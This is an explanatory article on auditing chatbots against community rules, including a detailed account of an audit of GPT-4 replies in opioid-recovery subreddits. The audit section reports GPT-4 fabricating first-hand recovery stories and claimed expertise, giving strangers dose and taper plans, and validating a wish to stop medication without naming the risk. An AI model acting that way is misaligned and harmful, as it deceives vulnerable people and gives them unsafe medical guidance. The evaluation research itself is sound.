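# Community-written rules as tests of chatbot behaviour

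## What does it mean to test a chatbot against a community's own rules?

Testing a chatbot against a community's own rules means checking its answers against the expectations that the community has written down. A community here is a set of people who share an identity, a place, a practice or an online space and who expect certain things of one another. Its written rules might be the posting rules of a subreddit (a topic forum on the website Reddit), a patient group's guidance for its members or the code of a local association. Better-known chatbot tests measure other things, such as whether the answers are correct or whether people in general prefer them.

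An invented example shows the parts of such a test. A tenants' association runs a chatbot for its members, who ask it about repairs, rent and letters from landlords. The committee writes three rules for it:

1. Never suggest withholding rent without naming the risk of eviction.
2. Give the association's advice line when a legal deadline is running.
3. Speak to members as neighbours.

The reason for the rent rule is also invented. One winter two members stopped paying rent over a broken boiler, and both lost their flats.

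### From a rule to a verdict

Each of the three is a community rule, an expectation about conduct that the community itself has written down. To check an answer against a rule, someone must first turn the rule into criteria, each a single checkable statement about a response. One criterion for the rent rule might be "If the response mentions withholding rent as an option, it states that the tenant could be evicted." One for the advice-line rule might be "If the member mentions a legal deadline that has not passed, the response gives the advice line's number." The neighbour rule is harder because neighbourliness has no single sign. "The response explains any legal term it uses" covers only a small part of neighbourliness, and a member could fairly object that it misses the point.

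A rubric consists of the criteria, instructions for applying them, and any weights. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of language models in Saudi dialect, gives the usual argument that separate pass-or-fail criteria improve agreement between raters, and that the marks show where an answer went wrong, which a single overall score does not.

Suppose a member writes that her heating has been off for three weeks and that she has until Friday to respond to court papers from her landlord. She asks whether she can stop paying rent. The chatbot replies that some tenants hold back rent until the repairs are done, that this could put her tenancy at risk, and that she should answer the papers in time. An adherence check is a verdict on whether one response meets one criterion, so this reply needs three. It fails the advice-line criterion because she faces a deadline and the reply doesn't include a number.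 It passes the criterion on legal terms. The verdict on eviction depends on whether "could put her tenancy at risk" states that she could be evicted. Most readers would probably say it does, but a committee member who remembers the boiler winter might fail the reply on the grounds that a worried tenant would overlook the phrase.

That committee member would be a community judge, a member of the community who gives verdicts on responses. An external annotator is someone outside the community who gives verdicts, such as a crowdworker, a researcher or a housing lawyer. A model judge is a language model prompted to give verdicts on another model's responses. To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels (often called "gold labels"), the human verdicts they treat as correct. If the lawyer would pass the reply on the eviction criterion and the committee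 member would fail it, a judge who passes it counts as right when the reference label comes from the lawyer and wrong when it comes from the committee member.

An audit applies the rubric to many responses and reports how the chatbot behaves. Suppose the association collects 200 replies, 31 of them mention withholding rent, and 12 of those 31 don't mention eviction. The committee can report that 94% of all replies comply with the rent rule, or that 39% of the replies that mentioned withholding rent broke it. Both figures are correct, but a tenant in arrears would care about the second.

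Whoever writes the criteria takes over some of the community's authority. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a paper on training models from public input, makes this point about vague principles. If a principle tells raters to prefer the response with the most good qualities, the raters end up deciding what is good. Precise rules make the checking more objective, but the paper also objects to asking the public for them, because people then mix what they want with their guesses about what a rule will achieve. The rent rule contains such a guess, that a tenant who reads the word "eviction" will be more careful.

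One answer is to involve community members in defining what is being tested. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) follow three steps from the social sciences: define a concept, build an instrument to measure it, and apply the instrument. They study images, but the same steps apply to chatbots. They held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, on what a proper image of a guide cane or a snake boat should show. Participants could debate this without knowing anything about the software that would later score the images.

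### Communities, crowds and professions

Criteria can also come from people who do not form a community, such as a crowd, which is a paid sample of strangers like the people who wrote the CoVal rubrics. *Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, describes a related case called Collective Constitutional AI. CIP and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, ran a deliberative process with a representative sample of the US public and trained a Claude model on the resulting principles. If the sampling is sound, those principles estimate what the wider public would say. The tenants' association cannot claim to represent tenants in general, but its rules are its own, and it can change them at a later meeting, whereas a sample cannot revise its principles once the study has ended.

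Recruiting workers from a community does not by itself give them much say over the test. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-down form of crowdsourcing in which intermediaries such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk hire community members as data workers, set the terms and decide what counts as an acceptable submission.

A profession's criteria rest on training and evidence. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, pairs 450 questions with 450 rubrics from specialists, in which each criterion is worth one to five points. Such criteria can conflict with a community's own expectations. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, found that GPT-4's replies to opioid-recovery subreddits used members' own words, such as "clean" and "addicts", which the US National Institute on Drug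 Abuse classes as stigmatising. In the tenants' case, a housing lawyer might point out that some places let tenants pay disputed rent into a protected account, and that a warning about eviction overstates the danger there. If the lawyer is right, the association has a reason to revise the rent rule, but this doesn't change whether a given reply complied with the rule as written.

### Where the idea came from

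*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to draw chatbot rules from people outside the laboratories. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the team at Google DeepMind ran eight online focus groups with 44 participants from four under-represented groups in the United States: women, Latina/o/x, African American and Southeast Asian people. Experts on hostile speech first listed themes for each group, and the researchers used one chatbot to provoke another into borderline replies on those themes. Participants rated a handful of the resulting dialogues for appropriateness on a seven-point scale, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again.

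Two of the researchers then turned the participants' comments into rules. When someone said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They merged near-duplicates, which left 38 rules, and had outside experts check that the wording was faithful to what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the published rulesets for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They classed 21% of the focus-group rules as concerning impartiality, a category with no rules for Claude or Llama 2 and one for Sparrow. Rules against harmful output made up 11% of the focus-group rules, compared with 31% to 73% in the developers' sets. Some of that gap must come from the material, because the researchers had chosen ambiguous remarks about the participants' own groups, which were more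 likely to prompt discussion of fairness than of weapons.

By the definition given above, STELA's rules are not quite community rules. As Bergman and colleagues acknowledge, participants did not propose the rules and did not have to reach a consensus. A vendor recruited the participants by demographic trait, and they took part under initials. They shared an identity but had no body that could adopt the ruleset, amend it or object to how it was used. The team also wanted the rules for training models, and left open how raters would apply them. One rule, for example, asks for several perspectives on a political issue and also for a clear note when one side has much stronger facts.

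Calls for local tests grew out of dissatisfaction with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Hamna and colleagues object that benchmarks are too generic, that most models learn mainly from English text and inherit its biases, and that tests often ignore dialect and local custom. For their own test of health chatbots in India, they interviewed five civil-society organisations and paid fifteen speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions and judge answers. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* also describes activists in Taiwan who need policy proposals summarised without a partisan tilt, and domestic-violence support networks in Mexico that need to know whether a system can sustain trauma-informed counselling in Spanish.

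These cases are good evidence that existing benchmarks omit some questions. They are weaker evidence that the results would be surprising, because a chatbot that leads the general benchmarks might also do well on the local questions, and nobody can tell without testing it.

### Written rules and unwritten norms

Communities have many norms that their members follow but have never written down, and researchers have to infer these unwritten norms from behaviour. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, did this for 13 subreddits by treating a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes as the community's approval. They adapted a 1960s social science model that plots expected approval against how far a behaviour goes, for instance from very rude to very polite. The peak of the curve marks the conduct that the group rewards most.

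Votes are messy evidence of the tone a community prefers, because a comment may do well for its timing or content instead. So Park and colleagues trained one model to predict a comment's score, used another to rewrite the comment along a single dimension, and compared the predicted scores of the two versions. In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, and they attribute the higher score to formality. Using this method, they found that r/askscience favours very supportive comments far more than its spin-off r/shittyaskscience does.

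This kind of inferred norm describes what the people who voted rewarded in other people's comments. Nobody has agreed to it as a rule, and vote totals can hide what a minority expects. It may not apply to a chatbot either, because members who enjoy sarcasm from one another could easily resent it from a machine.

A written rule has a better claim to represent the community, since somebody adopted it openly and members can read it, quote it and campaign against it. It can still be a poor guide to practice. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms through 26 moderators and 13 members. All 13 communities set aside times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. A subreddit that banned self-promotion had a "Promo Friday". A Discord server about UFOs prohibited spam and personal attacks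 but kept a channel where members spammed and insulted each other for hours, though moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there.

Abonizio and colleagues ask whether models should follow the published rules or the norms moderators apply in practice. For a test, the written rules seem the safer starting point, because the people who wrote them can say whether they still mean them and add the exceptions. A rubric copied from the UFO server's rules page without asking them would fail posts that the moderators deliberately leave up.

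A written rule may not represent anyone beyond the people who wrote it. Johnson and colleagues treated their workshop participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity. The tenants' committee has a stronger claim to represent others if the members elected it, but not much stronger if three people drafted the rules in one evening.

### Measuring agreement between judges

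Judges will differ over some answers wherever the criteria came from. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It runs high when nearly everything passes, because two raters who each passed nine answers in ten at random would match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the agreement observed and *p*ₑ for the agreement that chance would produce,

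κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. Suppose two raters check 100 of the tenants' chatbot's answers against one criterion:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: pass** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Rater A: fail** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 2 = 84 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.84. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) uses the convention that values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate discordance.

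Zec and colleagues regard results like this as a defect of kappa. Three of their evaluators judged whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities, and nearly always answered "individuals". They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues recommend AC1, a statistic whose estimate of chance agreement is calculated differently and never exceeds one half. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.80.

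Researchers who check model judges disagree about whether to report kappa when verdicts are lopsided. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven clinical criteria, reports kappa on the ground that it handles lopsided verdicts well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its verdicts are lopsided, and gives alternatives including raw agreement and AC1. The choice of measure can change how good a judge looks even when verdicts are less lopsided. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

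The tenants' association can see a problem in the low figure that it would miss in the high one. Each rater failed ten answers, but only two answers were on both lists, so the raters have almost no common view of what breaking the rule looks like. The association cannot tell from kappa whether the raters are careless, the criterion is loose, or violations are too rare to judge by. If an auditor publishes all four counts along with their preferred statistic, the association can at least see how few failures the figure is based on.

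## What does a complete audit look like, and what did one find?

In March 2026, Mittal and colleagues published an audit that covers the whole process, from communities' rules pages to a set of percentages. They studied five subreddits for people who want to stop or cut down on opioids. Many members take methadone or Suboxone, medicines that hold off withdrawal, and they ask one another about doses, side effects, clinics and relapse. Some members now post replies written by a chatbot, and they don't always say so. Mittal and colleagues wanted to know whether such replies follow the communities' norms, and what can go wrong when they do.

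### Listing the norms

The five subreddits (r/OpiatesRecovery, r/Suboxone, r/Methadone, r/Opiates and r/OpiatesWithdrawal) had 42 written rules between them. Mittal and colleagues dropped the rules about how to ask for help, about images, audio or video, and about who may take part. They also dropped an r/Suboxone rule that encourages members to disclose their use of AI, because checking it would have meant observing how people use the tools. Two of the authors sorted the remaining rules into six categories:

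- Do not give prescriptive guidance, such as unsolicited advice on doses.
- Do not reply off topic.
- Respect anonymity.
- Combat stigma.
- Do not help people buy or sell drugs or other products.
- Do not promote yourself.

Sorting rules into categories requires judgement. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), a history of how rules spread across Reddit, reports how closely three coders agreed when they classified the same 100 rules. Mittal and colleagues give no comparable figure for their six categories.

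They then added unwritten norms, drawn partly from the communities' votes, following the approach of Park and colleagues. From each subreddit they took the ten posts whose comment scores varied most, and compared the highest-scored comment on each post with the lowest. In one post, a member asked whether anyone regretted going on methadone. The top comment came from someone who had been homeless and now had an apartment, four cats and a dog. The bottom one said only that methadone was the "biggest mistake of my life". Two graduate students with experience of substance-use research listed the reasons they thought the community had preferred the top comment, and a third, more expert coder reviewed their lists. They concluded that members reward hope, validation, plain language, community slang and first-hand stories, and mark down venting, vagueness and hostility to medication.

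The other source was academic literature. A search of three databases returned 894 articles, or 738 without duplicates. Mittal and colleagues narrowed these to 49 and added 12 from the reference lists, for a total of 61. Many of these are about other groups, such as people with breast cancer, diabetes or dementia, and members of weight-loss forums. Some norms in the final list come only from this literature, including the norm that a reply should reflect the poster's feelings back to them. That may well be good practice in a recovery forum, but it did not come from the rules or votes in these five subreddits.

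Mittal and colleagues set aside four of the 25 norms on the merged list, mostly because those four concern long-term relationships and the audit looked at single replies. Only six of the remaining 21 are backed by a written rule. Outsiders inferred the other fifteen from votes or took them from published studies, so most of the audit tests GPT-4 against expectations that no community had adopted in writing.

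### Producing and judging the answers

The posts came from an existing collection of Reddit questions about opioid use, written between January 2018 and September 2021. Mittal and colleagues chose that period because it predates ChatGPT. They kept 17,341 posts from the five subreddits and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one reply to each.

The prompt gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name and description and asked for a reply that someone could offer to the poster there, but it did not include the subreddit's rules. The audit therefore measures how often GPT-4 met the norms without being told them. A chatbot given the rules in its prompt might do better, though the improvement might be small. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and Overdorf, 2026) warns that rules in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour.

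Asking a chatbot for a reply to post on the subreddit also invites it to sound like a member. This prompt suits a study of what members might paste into a thread. But a person who asks a chatbot directly about tapering (lowering a dose step by step) could get an answer in quite a different voice, and the audit has no data on that.

Mittal and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3 to judge the replies. They chose a model from a different family than those that wrote the replies so that the judge would not favour its own kind of writing. They set up a separate judge for each of the 21 norms. Each judge received the norm's definition, the post and the reply, along with explained examples where the norm called for them, and returned 1 if the reply conformed and 0 if it did not. If all 21 judges read every reply, they gave about 364,000 verdicts, far more than a few people could give.

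### Checking the judges

To test how accurate the judges were, Mittal and colleagues drew 50 posts and replies at random for each norm. Two of the authors, both graduate students, labelled the replies by hand. A third annotator, with expertise in clinical substance use and social computing, reviewed the labels, settled disagreements and set the reference labels. No member or moderator of the subreddits took part in this step. Mittal and colleagues suggest that later work could involve moderators and people seeking support in the search for risks, but they don't suggest this for the labelling. The choice of labellers affects how to read every percentage, because a judge counts as accurate when it agrees with these three people.

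The students worked from the same definitions and examples as Llama-3. This is a sensible way to test whether a model applies a definition as its writers intended, but it cannot show whether the definition matches what community members mean by a word like "prescriptive". Mittal and colleagues don't report how often the two students agreed before the expert stepped in, so readers cannot tell which norms were hard for people to apply.

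The study summarises each judge's performance with a statistic called F1, which combines two others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference labels count 20 of the 50 replies as meeting a norm. The judge passes 18 replies, and 15 of those are among the 20. Its precision, the share of its passes that are correct, is 15/18 or 0.83. Its recall, the share of the true passes that it found, is 15/20 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

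F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For this judge F1 is 0.79. A perfect judge would get 1.

F1 depends on which verdict is treated as the target. The same imaginary judge failed 32 replies, including 27 of the 30 true fails, so its F1 for spotting fails is 0.87. F1 can also be misleadingly high when nearly every reply meets the norm. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would get an F1 for passes of 0.57 in this example, but 0.97 on a norm that 95% of replies meet.

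In the opioid audit, F1 ranged from 0.70 for citing sources to 0.95 for instilling hope and for matching support to the poster's needs. For some norms, F1 is lower than both precision and recall. The judge for prescriptive guidance, for example, has a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.74. The formula above always gives an F1 between precision and recall, so the published figures are probably averages of separate scores for passes and fails.

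Fifty replies are too few to test the judge on rare cases. The judge found that just over 1% of replies broke the norm against self-promotion, so a random fifty would contain fewer than one of them on average. Its F1 of 0.94 is therefore poor evidence that it can recognise self-promotion. For the norm to cite sources, compliance is the rare case, and at the reported rate only two or three replies in fifty would have met it.

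*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, gives some idea of how much depends on the choice of reference labels. It tested how well models given a subreddit's name, description and rules could predict whether moderators would approve or remove a comment. Google's Gemini Flash had a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals) of between 0.46 and 0.60, depending on the type of case. The two tasks differ a good deal, and moderators may remove a comment for reasons that its text does not show. Still, real moderators' decisions seem to be much harder for a model to reproduce than labels from researchers who share its definitions.

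### The rates

The table gives the share of GPT-4's replies that met each of fifteen norms, according to the judges, with each judge's F1.

| Norm | Written rule behind it? | Replies that met it | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-promotion | Yes | 98.76% | 0.94 |
| No buying or selling | Yes | 96.24% | 0.94 |
| Respect anonymity | Yes | 94.37% | 0.94 |
| Combat stigma | Yes | 71.16% | 0.75 |
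| No prescriptive guidance | Yes | 65.01% | 0.74 |
| Match support to the poster's needs | Yes | 60.01% | 0.95 |
| Avoid information overload | No | 85.24% | 0.76 |
| Reflect the poster's feelings | No | 80.77% | 0.86 |
| Use community slang | No | 80.42% | 0.81 |
| Validate | No | 75.03% | 0.76 |
| Instil hope | No | 60.27% | 0.95 |
| Point to similar people or groups | No | 39.03% | 0.74 |
| Identify as a trusted expert | No | 35.18% | 0.74 |
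| Share lived experience | No | 30.02% | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | No | 5.14% | 0.70 |

The most worrying violations of a written rule were the 34.99% of replies that broke the norm against prescriptive guidance. GPT-4 recommended doses, taper schedules and ways of taking a drug to people whose history it did not have. When one poster wrote only that they were considering a taper, it laid out a plan to drop to 2 mg for a week and then to 1 mg. It also prescribed push-ups every morning to someone in withdrawal, with no information on whether they could do them.

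Almost 40% of replies did not fit what the poster needed. One poster asked about recovery without medication, and GPT-4 listed medications. Others wrote in distress and got information when they wanted comfort.

Only 5.14% of GPT-4's replies passed the test for citing sources, and the rate of useful citation is probably lower, because even the replies that passed tended to mention unnamed research or reputable organisations. But the figure is less striking than it first seems, because the norm is unwritten and Mittal and colleagues did not score any human comments for comparison. If members hardly ever cite sources either, GPT-4 behaved like everyone else on the forum.

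The same gap affects the other rates, and earlier work suggests that the human baseline may not be high. *Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder* (Mittal, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit replies with a model's and found that all five myths it looked for were more common in the Reddit replies. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) compared GPT-4 replies to 112 posts with the top-voted human comments and reached the conclusion in its title. Neither result shows that GPT-4 follows a subreddit's rules better than members do, but both are reasons not to read "35% of replies gave prescriptive advice" as "35% of replies were worse than a person's".

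Mittal and colleagues observe that GPT-4 did best on written rules of conduct and suggest that these rules probably appear in its training data. They advise communities to write down more of what they expect. The advice may be good, but the table supports it only weakly. The three written rules with the highest rates forbid things a text generator has little occasion to do, such as advertising a clinic or selling something. GPT-4 did worse on the other three written rules than on several unwritten norms.

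The judges' known mistakes also bias some rates. Mittal and colleagues reviewed the errors and found that the judge for prescriptive guidance had failed a reply that merely repeated the poster's own dose, so 34.99% may be somewhat too high. The judge for information overload had failed long replies whose length the human annotators thought justified. The judges for lived experience and expertise had passed replies for phrases like "I completely understand your frustration", which claim no experience, so it would be wrong to report that GPT-4 invented a personal history in 30% of its replies. The audit does not correct the rates for such errors. With 17,341 replies, the sampling error on a rate like 34.99% is under one percentage point, but a judge that is wrong on perhaps a quarter of replies could shift the rate by ten points or more if its mistakes are mostly in the same direction.

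All these rates come from one version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, which dates from June 2023. Mittal and colleagues describe it as the most capable text generator available when they did the work, but OpenAI and its competitors have since replaced it many times, and the percentages do not describe the chatbots that members use now. A published repeat on current models is hard to find. Such a repeat could borrow the design of *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a later audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit. That audit uses 10,000 queries, 500 from each subreddit, and includes smaller communities because findings from the largest would apply only to those.

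### Replies that meet a norm and do harm

The study's expert review is the part most likely to remain useful after GPT-4 is replaced. Three authors with clinical expertise in substance use read the same 50 posts and replies per norm used to check the judges. Two of them listed the problems they saw, and the third merged the lists and added what was missing. Some problems were plain violations of the norm, but others appeared in replies that had met it.

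The clearest case concerns lived experience. GPT-4 told a poster who was frustrated with Suboxone, "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself". The reply easily passes an adherence check because the norm favours disclosing first-hand experience, but GPT-4 invented the experience. In another reply, GPT-4 said it had started on 2 mg, which was a bit high for it, and advised the poster to try less. That reply also breaks the rule against prescriptive guidance, and the false story makes the advice more persuasive.

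First-hand stories show members of these communities what others have been through. *Self-Disclosure and Social Support in a Web-Based Opioid Recovery Community*, a study of r/OpiatesRecovery, describes a forum with more than 50,000 subscribers whose title line is "You are not alone in this fight". When a member writes that she came off Suboxone, readers learn that somebody has done it. They can't learn that from the same sentence written by GPT-4, but a criterion that looks only at the text will pass both. It would also pass a human who lied, though members can look at a person's earlier posts, ask questions and remember the answers.

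The norm of identifying as a trusted expert works the same way. In the comments that Mittal and colleagues studied, members rewarded a clinic owner who explained why clinics may keep patients on after a relapse. GPT-4 met the norm by referring to what it had learned "over the years".

Validation went wrong for a different reason. When a poster wanted to stop taking medication for opioid use disorder, GPT-4 replied that the feeling was completely valid and didn't mention risk. The reviewers thought a good supporter would have gently asked why and, if necessary, steered the person towards something safer. Recovery Research Institute's *How do people ask for substance use support on Reddit?* reports that people come to Reddit for accountability as well as validation. Joshua White, who founded the psychedelic peer-support line Fireside Project, says in DoubleBlind, a magazine about psychedelics,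 that validation can help reduce harm but is sometimes dangerous, and that a human has a sense of which situation is which.

The rubric contradicts itself on slang. The judge for community slang was told to pass any reply that used such terms, and the examples in its prompt included "clean", "dirty", "addict" and "addicts". Another judge checked for stigmatising language, so a reply that calls the poster an addict can pass one judge and fail the other because of the same word. Among members, "high-functioning addict" can be an affectionate joke because the speaker is an addict too, which GPT-4 is not. Most of the slang was probably harmless, though. The two judges' pass rates, 80.42% and 71.16%, add up to 151.58%, so if the judges are right, at least 51.58% of replies used community terms and also met the norm on stigma. Terms like "subs" for Suboxone and "WD" for withdrawal would do both.

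None of these four norms is a written rule. Researchers inferred them from upvotes and the literature, and upvotes reflect what members like to hear from other members. A recovery forum might never adopt "share your lived experience" as a requirement, and a moderator considering it as a rule for chatbots would probably soon notice that a chatbot has no lived experience to share. The reviewers also found that following the written rule against prescriptive guidance caused harm. Some replies hedged so much about the benefits and risks of treatment that a poster who seemed to need urgent clinical follow-up got no clear direction.

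Harm and compliance thus vary separately, as examples from the audit show:

| | Reply does no harm | Reply may do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the norm** | It writes "subs" for Suboxone. | It makes up a story about quitting Suboxone. |
| **Breaks the norm** | It uses no slang and spells out "withdrawal". | It sets out a taper plan for a stranger. |

Adherence rates combine the two cells in the top row. The judges could not have separated the two, because they were prompted to decide only whether the reply conformed.

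The expert review lists kinds of problem without counting them, so nobody knows whether harmful conformity affected one conforming reply in five or one in five hundred. The reviewers identified risks by reading replies and did not follow up anyone who had received a risky one. The posters never saw GPT-4's answers, which Mittal and colleagues generated years after the questions were posted. The fabricated stories count as deception even without follow-up, but the claim that overly cheerful reassurance drives members away from a community is a reasonable guess that the study did not test.

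### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is to rewrite the rule for chatbots. "Share lived experience" would become a criterion such as "The response does not claim personal experience of drug use, treatment or recovery." GPT-4's 30%, with the judge's mistakes removed, would then count as a failure rate rather than a success rate.

Communities have begun to write rules about AI, though mostly for other purposes. *AI Rules?* (2024), a survey of subreddit policies on AI-generated content, found that the number of subreddits with such rules almost doubled in a year, but that they were less common in communities for social support, where the invented stories would hurt most. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities, found four kinds of subreddit rules:

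- outright bans on AI-generated content
- permission under conditions, such as one AI post per user per week
- special rules for AI art or tools
- rules that never mention AI

The subreddit r/aianimeart requires every submission to be AI-generated. Rules like this cover whether members may post AI material, but a rubric also needs rules about what the material must contain. Mayo Clinic's guidance for its patient forum, *What is Generative AI?*, comes closer. It describes the forum as a place for "sharing real health experiences", tells members that they do not need to use AI, and makes them responsible for the accuracy of any AI output they post.

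Rewriting a rule can stop a chatbot from telling a false story, but it doesn't help the poster who wanted a true one. Mittal and colleagues propose that moderators encourage members to add a label discouraging AI replies to posts that ask for lived experience or medical expertise, or that involve high risk. On those posts, it may be best for a chatbot not to reply, or to reply briefly and leave the question to members. A rubric that scores only the content of replies would need an added criterion to reward either choice.

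The second option is to keep the rule and add an applicability condition, which states when the rule applies. The rule on expertise could apply only to speakers who have some, so an audit of a chatbot would skip it. The rule on validation needs a condition about the post, for example "If the poster describes distress and is not considering a dangerous step, the response acknowledges how they feel."

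Specifying when a norm applies also corrects its compliance rate. The norm to cite sources applies to replies that give factual guidance, but Mittal and colleagues report that 5.14% of all replies cited sources. If, hypothetically, 60% of replies gave factual guidance and those replies contained all the citations, their rate would be 8.6%, which is still poor.

Conditions require someone to decide whether a step is dangerous, which can be harder than applying the original criterion. They also remove the riskiest posts from the count. If the validation criterion no longer applies to a person who wants to stop methadone, another criterion has to cover that person, perhaps "If the poster wants to stop medication, the response names the risk of relapse and asks about the reason."

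An auditor can also leave the community's rules unchanged and run a separate harm check on the same replies. For each norm, the report would then give the number of replies that met it and how many of those raised a concern. This seems the safest choice for a first audit, since outsiders would not have to edit the rules, and it would show which rules need rewriting. The experts' list could supply most of the criteria for the harm check, including invented experience, agreement with a risky plan, advice based on guesses about the poster, and long answers to posts that mention suicide or injecting.

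A harm check needs reference labels too. Clinicians are the natural people to supply them for doses and withdrawal, but it is less obvious who should judge vocabulary. A clinician would fail a reply that congratulates someone on being "clean", while a community member who has counted her clean days for two years may see nothing wrong with it.

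## How does a rule become a criterion that different raters can apply?

The clinician and the community member who disagree about "clean" may both be reading the norm carefully. The norm is to combat stigma, but nobody has written down whether "clean" counts as stigma when it is meant kindly. Raters can apply a rule consistently only if someone settles such questions beforehand and writes the answers into the criterion.

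### Three steps of measurement

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they measure job satisfaction or political ideology. Robert Adcock and David Collier described a way to handle it in a political science journal in 2001, and Hanna Wallach and colleagues adapted their scheme for AI in 2025. The three steps in Johnson and colleagues' image study come from this scheme, where they are called systematisation, operationalisation and application.

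For the tenants' association, systematisation means deciding what counts as suggesting that a tenant withhold rent and what counts as naming the risk. Operationalisation means writing the criterion and its instructions and choosing a judge. Application means having that judge rate the 200 replies.

Members without technical training can contribute most to the definition, because the questions there are about their own lives, such as whether "some tenants hold back rent" is a suggestion, or whether a frightened person would take in the words "tenancy at risk". The committee knows more about this than an engineer does. In most AI evaluations, though, participants only rate the outputs, after someone else has decided what the ratings mean.

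Keeping the steps apart also helps people see what they are arguing about. In the earlier example, the housing lawyer and the committee member read the same words in the chatbot's reply but differ over what "naming the risk" means, so more careful rating would not settle their disagreement.

Adcock and Collier expect people to revise a definition that proves too hard to measure. If community members attend only one workshop, the researchers make those revisions without them.

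### What members added in the image study

Johnson and colleagues held their workshops between December 2024 and April 2025, with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK participants discussed guide canes and braille notetakers (electronic devices for reading and writing braille). The Tamil Nadu groups discussed the board game Pallanguzhi and a drum called the Mridangam. The Kerala groups discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat.

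Participants reviewed ten or sixteen pictures of an object, most of them AI-generated, and said whether a company could show each one to the public, and why. Blind participants heard a description of each picture and could bring a sighted partner. The groups then discussed what an acceptable picture needs to show.

The research team sorted the remarks into visible features and reasons. The features became yes-or-no criteria, five to ten for each object, and the reasons became their headings. One heading for the cane is that a blind person must be able to use it, and the criteria below it include a tip at the bottom and no curved handle. Another is that nobody should confuse it with things that sighted people mostly use, which excludes wooden walking sticks. A picture had to meet every criterion to count as culturally appropriate.

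To see what the members had added, the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. For the saree, its criteria overlapped heavily with the participants', but it allowed silk where they required cotton. For the notetaker, it required a screen, which is no use to a blind person. For the Mridangam, it left out the black circular membrane on the drumheads that gives the drum its tone. For the cane, it required a red band, but the researchers had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the user is deaf-blind.

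A newer model might get all of this right, but accuracy alone would not determine which of two correct pictures the members want. Some notetakers have an ordinary QWERTY keyboard and others have a braille one. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures of the braille kind, which fits their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues present this preference as a reason to involve communities even when a model gets the facts right. But their finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so the preference never affected a score.

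The team also left out features on which participants disagreed, such as red tape on canes. Raters will agree more often on the remaining features, but the test no longer covers a minority's objections. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that these omissions may reproduce the dominant view within a community.

A team member who applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures matched the participants' majority verdict on over 80% of them. That figure is inflated because the team had used the same verdicts to write the rubrics. Participants had disagreed on a third of the pictures.

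### Applying the rubrics without having been in the room

For each object, the workshop leader, a coauthor who had not engaged with the participants, and GPT-4o scored the same 50 new pictures from five image generators. In the table, the second column gives the share of pictures that the leader passed, and the next columns give how often each of the other judges' overall verdicts matched the leader's. The last column, calculated from the second, gives how often a judge would match the leader by automatically failing every picture.

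| Object | Leader passed | Coauthor matched | GPT-4o matched | Failing everything would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

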